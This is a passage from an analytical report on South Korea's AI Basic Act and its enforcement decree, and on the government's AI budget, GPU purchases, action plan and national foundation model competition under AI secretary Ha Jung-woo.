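Lawmakers say that 80–90% of the Act is about promoting industry (Seungmin Helen Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The rest places duties on companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, gives most of the details.

| Type of AI | What it includes | Main duties |
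|---|---|---|
| Generative | Systems that produce content such as text or images | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI; label its output, and do so clearly if people could mistake it for something real |
| High-impact | Systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as energy, health care and transport | Tell users in advance; manage risks; explain results; protect users; name a supervisor; keep records for five years |
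| Very large | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two further tests | Take the safety measures in Article 32 of the Act |

According to Digital Today, the two further tests for very large systems are whether they use state-of-the-art technology and whether they pose a broad, serious risk to basic rights.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, is a total for all of training, although some English accounts wrongly describe it as a speed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If Naver had trained its 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA once on the full corpus of 560 billion tokens, the total would have been about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. A model that used 500 billion parameters for every token would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach it.

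Companies do not have to tell users that they are using AI when its use is obvious or purely internal. A company that offers a high-impact service built on another firm's AI meets its duties if the developer has already met them. Anyone unsure whether a system is high-impact can ask the science ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend the deadline once by another 30.

The AI Basic Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is suspending fines and investigations for at least the first year, outside exceptional cases.

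The Act also provides a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2024. Nam Cheol-gi, a ministry official, had told the July 2024 seminar that the institute would provide technical support for safety and would not be a regulator.

### Who shaped the decree

The Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree. The science ministry was planning to soften the law before Ha entered government. In April 2025 it announced that it might use the decree to limit investigations of companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon told his confirmation hearing on 14 July that he supported suspending the fines.

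The ministry presented a first draft to the AI council on 8 September, the day the council launched. The ministry promised only the "minimum necessary" regulation and a period of guidance before any fines, but had not decided how long that period would last (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). A task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had held 74 meetings on the rules. On 17 September the ministry set a minimum of one year for the guidance period (The Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). Bae told lawmakers on 29 October that he was also considering pausing investigations (The Asia Business Daily, *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*).

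The formal draft followed on 12 November, and the public had until 22 December to comment. It kept the main limits from September, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the relief for companies that use other firms' AI. Foreign companies would still need a local representative only if they had annual revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users in South Korea, or had previously had problems with the regulator.

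The ministry or Bae made all the documented decisions. Ha's office coordinated AI policy, so he may well have influenced them in private, but he made no known public statement on the Act during his ten months as AI secretary. The decree fits his 2024 advice, since it puts promotion first and departs from the EU's approach, but the ministry was moving in that direction without him.

### Too strict or too weak

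Korean companies mainly wanted more time and clearer rules. Days after the Act passed, an internet industry association published a paper on "Promotion Laws That Block Industry" (The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*). At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, a participant called for two to three years without enforcement (The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*). In October the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a asked for start-ups to get three years' relief from fines and investigations, and at least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029.

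In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, which Seungmin Helen Lee cites, 98% did not feel ready to comply. Small firms often have no legal staff to work out whether their products are high-impact. The American trade group CCIA (2025) complained that the draft also failed to separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that build it into their services.

The American think tank ITIF objects to the Act's duties themselves, so more time would not resolve its objections. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praises the Act's ambition in uniting strategy, promotion and regulation, but calls its regulatory mandates "blunt". In the Korean version, ITIF argues that the regulatory part rests on a misdiagnosis of AI's risks. It expects computing thresholds, labels and reports on high-impact systems to create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

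ITIF has a point about thresholds, because a small model that screens job applicants can do more harm than a large one that writes poems. But the Act covers the small model under its high-impact rules, and size alone does not make the large one subject to the safety duty.

Civil society groups think the Act does too little for people affected by AI. Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, said in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* that the ministry had excluded such groups and had not consulted the National Human Rights Commission. The ministry and its own agencies now review assessments of AI's effects on basic rights. Chang wants the government to treat AI as social policy and to give workers and citizens a real say. The ministry says it gathered opinions from civic groups before the November draft, but this does not address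 Chang's complaint that it left out the Commission, the body with the most expertise on human rights.

Lee illustrates the gap in protection with xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image and impose a modest fine if the label was missing, but would do nothing else for the victim. A separate law on sexual violence sets a prison term of up to five years for people who make explicit deepfakes to distribute them.

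In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min concluded from the September draft that the Act's regulatory side was largely symbolic. That seems right for big companies, at least for now, since a $20,000 fine would hardly deter them even if the ministry imposed it. Start-ups can still lose time and money finding out whether the Act applies to them. Clearer criteria for high-impact AI would help both start-ups and the people the Act is meant to protect, but delaying fines further would not solve the start-ups' problem.

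### Experience since January 2026

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. With fines and investigations mostly on hold, its first months provide little evidence of whether the duties protect anyone or hold companies back. The grace period has not cleared up confusion by itself. After six months, companies were still raising concerns about how to tell whether a system was high-impact, according to the newspaper 이데일리. Amendments that took effect on 21 July dealt with other matters, such as having public bodies consider AI products first.

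Lawmakers have continued to propose changes to the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports nine between 22 June and 3 August alone. One bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Others would make companies limit what AI agents can do, or would expand the high-impact category to include systems that assign and manage workers. Another would ease the rules by dropping the labelling requirement for minor edits such as colour correction. Ahn Cheol-soo, the critic of sovereign AI, proposed dividing the labelling duties between developers and service providers, and has also called for a yearly review of the Act (The Asia Business Daily).

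At his first press conference as vice chair of the AI council, in August 2026, Ha promised to remove obstacles facing industry, such as the difficulty of getting data centres approved, Nam reported. On 6 November he chaired a council meeting that adopted common principles for AI legislation, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they propose new ones. Defence and security, which the Act excludes, will get separate legislation (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

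According to the Electronic Times, Ha told the meeting that ministries should put the Act at the centre when writing their own AI laws, so that companies can predict the rules and the public can feel safe. In August 2024, he had advised parliament not to spend its energy on a basic law.

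## What the government did on AI while Ha was secretary

Most of the big AI programmes South Korea is running in late 2026 began during Ha's first six months as AI secretary. He worked on the outlines of several of them, including the national foundation model project and the AI data centre policy, according to 장 (2026), in *하정우, 국가AI전략위로…李정부 AI 삼각축 재편 마무리*. Other bodies, mainly the science ministry, carried them out.

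| Date (2025) | Move | Responsible body | Ha's documented part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Pledge of 100 trillion won in public and private AI investment | President's office | Took office after the announcement | State AI spending has risen steeply; the private share is unclear |
| June | Pledge of 50,000 government GPUs | Science ministry | Worked on AI data centre policy | Deadline is the end of 2028 |
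| June | National foundation model project | Science ministry | Worked on the outline | Three teams remain; two finalists due in February 2027 |
| 8 September | Launch of the AI council | President | Helped to launch it | Ha is vice chair |
| 31 October | Nvidia agreement on more than 260,000 GPUs | Government and four companies | Worked on AI data centre policy | Ha says GPUs are still short |
| November | Draft AI action plan | AI council | Chaired the chief AI officers' council, which discussed it | Final version in force since February |

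### The 100 trillion won pledge and the budget

By the time Ha took office, the government had announced that the state and companies would together invest 100 trillion won (about $73 billion) in AI, according to BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*. Some trade publications mistakenly printed $735 billion, about ten times the correct figure.

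For 2026, President Lee asked the National Assembly for 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times the 2025 amount. The science ministry's part was roughly 5.1 trillion. For 2027 the ministry requested 9.42 trillion, an increase of 84.3% (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). That was 57% of the government's proposed AI spending, so the total was about 16.5 trillion. The two years' requests add up to nearly 27 trillion won, about a quarter of the pledge, not counting private money. In a speech to the Assembly in November 2026, Lee gave a larger figure of 21.3 trillion won, about double the 2026 amount, but it covered semiconductors and other large projects as well as AI (최, 2026, *李, 첨단산업 성장 시대 연다…반도체·AI '21.3조' R&D '39.5조' 투자*).

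The private half is harder to judge. In December 2025 the government launched a 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries, with about 30 trillion won intended for AI and half of the total due to come from private investors. But Korean technology companies would have bought GPUs and built data centres without a pledge, and it is hard to separate that spending from spending the government prompted.

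In 2024 Ha complained that the state was reluctant to invest directly. It has since overcome that reluctance, and the worry now is whether anyone will use the results. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that after the Assembly's plenary session of 2 December 2026, people in industry and universities urged the government to become an early customer for Korean AI.

### GPUs and the Nvidia agreement

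The government also promised to acquire 50,000 GPUs. Critics worried that a few large companies would end up with them. According to BizHankook, Ha replied that the state could guarantee fair distribution if it owned the chips.

The government's first GPU purchase used 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget that the Assembly had passed before Lee took office. In July 2025 the science ministry chose NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud to buy and run the 13,136 GPUs. The 2026 budget proposal added 15,000, and the 2027 proposal added 10,000 of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, for 3.85 trillion won. If all of them arrive, the government will have about 38,000. Its action plan sets a target of at least 50,000 by the end of 2028, although a background passage in the plan still gives the date as 2030.

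On 31 October 2025 Lee met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, and Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and Naver Cloud 60,000. The government's share was no larger than the number it had already promised to acquire, so the agreement mainly helped it to buy scarce chips.

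The agreement also tied the country more closely to one American supplier. In August 2026 Ha told 최 and 안 that the government had obtained a considerable number of GPUs but not enough, and that complete dependence on one company was a risk. He wanted to use more Korean AI chips. Under the action plan, the science ministry has until the end of 2026 to work out how to introduce them and until 2030 to buy them in quantity.

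### The AI council and its action plan

The AI council, which Ha helped launch in 2025, replaced a presidential committee that Yoon's government had set up the year before. In August 2024, Ha told Yoo that he had high hopes for the committee but that officials had given him no chance to offer an opinion while they prepared it. He thought they should hear from more experts and companies.

The new council held about 100 meetings in its first three months, including a debate that ran over two days. Ha's clearest formal role was to chair the chief AI officers' council, which discussed the draft plan. The AI council finished the draft in November 2025, presented it to 330 organisations on 30 December and published the final version in February 2026. It has three pillars and twelve areas:

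- **An AI innovation ecosystem:** computing and data infrastructure, next-generation technology, skilled people, AI models, and regulatory reform.
- **AI across the country:** industry, public services, the regions, culture, and defence.
- **A contribution to a global "AI basic society":** AI in welfare, work and education at home, and international initiatives.

The plan breaks these areas into 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121 of them. One is to found a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026, an idea Ha and Han Sang-ki had proposed in *AI War 2.0*. Others respond to a fire at a government data centre on 26 September 2025, after which Lee ordered a fundamental overhaul of how the state runs its computer systems.

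Ha called the plan the council's greatest achievement because it set out what each ministry should do and let the council check progress. Of its 326 recommendations, 81 were due by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of that year. The deadlines make the plan more useful than a list of ambitions, but many of the recommendations only require a ministry to write another plan, so the ministry could meet the deadline without changing much.

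Ha most regretted that urgent work had slowed while the council lacked leadership. He was partly responsible for the wider leadership gap, since he and the council's vice chair, Lim Mun-yeong, had both left to run for parliament. On returning, Ha said the council had so far concentrated on strategy and now had to produce results that people could feel (Jie, 2026, *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*). The council can influence ministries through their performance reviews and by commenting on their AI budgets, but the budget ministry still decides how much money they get.

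### How the national foundation model project works

The project aimed to produce a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups applied after the launch in June 2025. The science ministry reviewed their proposals, interviewed ten groups, and on 4 August chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to eliminate teams in stages, giving more computing power to those left, until two remained.

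The state offered the teams GPUs, training data and help with hiring researchers. Each team received about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. An official said in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) that renting 1,000 for six months costs around 40 billion won, or 120 billion for the three remaining teams.

Each team had to design its own model and train it from scratch rather than adapt a foreign one. Teams could use published designs and open-source code, but the ministry expected them to start with untrained parameters, so that everything the model learned came from their own training. This rule became a problem for Naver Cloud, whose model used an Alibaba image-processing component with its trained parameters. Naver argued that the component was replaceable and that the core of the model was its own.

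On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated both Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI had scored too low. Naver Cloud's score was high enough, but the ministry ruled that its model did not meet the independence standard because it reused a foreign component. The decision was harsh, since a language model can work without that component, but reusing it meant that Naver had not trained the whole system itself. The ministry then held an extra selection round, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place.

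### The second round

After complaints about the first round, the ministry raised the points related to independence and practical use from 10 to 15. In August 2026 it cut the four teams to three. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the scores.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
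| Tests by a Korean state agency | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG AI Research) |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG AI Research) |

The experts judged each team's technology, results and likely economic effect, and checked that its model met the minimum standard of independence. The state agency's tests covered mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean and the ability to follow instructions.

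Motif was eliminated despite having the strongest model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several international tests. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry's formula made each index point worth about a quarter of a point in the competition, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG gained it only about 4 points out of 100, which it could easily lose elsewhere in the scoring.

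Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had fallen behind on usability. 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*, reported this as the deciding factor, although Ryu also told 안 that the gaps were too small for any one category to be decisive. After a team was accused of tailoring its model to the tests, Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry deducted no points.

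Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores and criteria, but it did not get its place back. The ministry had good reason to reward models that companies could use, but it gave surprisingly little weight to the one test that compared the teams with foreign models, even though the project's headline target was performance.

### Whether the project worked

The ministry said that all four models scored about 31 or higher on the index, and that the gap with the world's best had narrowed since the first round. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the model from Motif, a small company, ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

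The three surviving teams were still far from the 95% target. Motif came tenth with 47, so the world's leading model must have scored at least 47. Upstage therefore reached at most 79% of the leader's score, SK Telecom at most 74% and LG AI Research at most 66%. Another test might give different percentages, but the choice of test is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

The project looks better when judged by the number of models. The American research organisation Epoch AI included all four second-round models in its list of notable AI models, and Stanford University's annual AI Index uses Epoch's data for its country comparisons. Ha disputed the index's 2024 count of Korean models as too low, and later credited the new government for the country's 2026 ranking. The project probably did help, because it paid several teams to build large models. But if Ha was right about the 2024 count,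 that count is a poor baseline for measuring what the government achieved. Counts also don't show how close any of the models is to the frontier.

Ha himself was less confident by August 2026. He told reporters that the government should review whether the project was still true to its purpose, whether it "remains viable", and how to narrow the gap with frontier models, according to Nam. A week later he said that both rounds could have been better and that the ministry and the council's experts should improve the evaluation together (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). He still favored state support, arguing that no country outside the United States and China could compete by leaving AI to private companies.

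The government responded with a second programme. From March 2027, it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in developing a frontier model, with matching money from private investors. Most of the state's share is for the 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, and the rest is for data and talent (김, 2026, *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*). Ryu admitted that 1,000 GPUs per team would not be enough to catch up and said that companies and experts wanted resources concentrated (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). This is a serious criticism of the original design, which spread scarce chips over several teams for more than a year.

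이 reported that the foundation model project will continue alongside it, with a third evaluation in February 2027 and support for the two winners afterwards. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that companies or public bodies would choose them once a Korean frontier model existed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Han Dong-hoon, the lawmaker who beat Ha in the Busan by-election, rejected the government's explanation that the AI landscape had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

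Han was a political rival, but the criticism is fair. Anyone who set a target in 2025 of reaching 95% of the frontier should have expected the frontier to move. The new programme's goal is more modest. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete as an equal with American companies and hoped to come close to the best Chinese models. Companies can already download many of those models, so the programme's backers will have to show why a Korean equivalent is worth several trillion won. So far, the foundation model project has done more to build up Korean developers than to close the gap with the frontier.

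### Naver, LG and the "revolving door"

On 23 June 2025 Lee also nominated Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive, as minister for small businesses and start-ups. Some observers expected certain companies to benefit, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era'*. An official in the president's office replied that the country had to discard the idea that it was favouring particular companies, and that it needed people who could break down barriers between the public and private sectors. The reply did not address how the government would handle decisions that affected these people's former employers.

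Naver did get some government business, as one of the three cloud companies in the first GPU purchase and one of the first five teams in the foundation model project. It was an obvious candidate for both because it was one of the few Korean companies with its own cloud and its own large models. The strongest evidence against favouritism is that the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the foundation model project in January 2026, while Ha was still AI secretary. That August, the ministry gave the contracts for "AI for All", a free public chatbot and agent service, to three groups, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT rather than Naver.

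Bae's position was more awkward than Ha's because his ministry ran a competition that his former employer, LG AI Research, had entered. LG's model scored lowest of the four on the international index but came first with the experts and the public. There is no evidence that Bae influenced those scores, and the judges came from outside the ministry. Still, publishing every team's full results would have made the outcome easier to trust.

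On 20 June 2026, after reports had named Ha as the likely vice chair of the AI council, the conservative People Power Party called the plan a "revolving-door" appointment and demanded that Lee withdraw it. Its spokesman, Park Sung-hoon, asked whether elections were a career-management programme for the president's aides, the Busan Ilbo reported. Park said voters had rejected Ha barely two weeks earlier and that some members of Lee's own party were also uneasy.

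Lee went ahead in August. Chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik said the office had chosen Ha for his ability after considering a range of candidates, and people in the industry hoped that Ha's return would restore continuity, according to 장 (2026), in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. Ha was plainly qualified, and losing a local election is weak evidence of whether someone can run AI policy, but continuity had broken down partly because he left to stand in that election.
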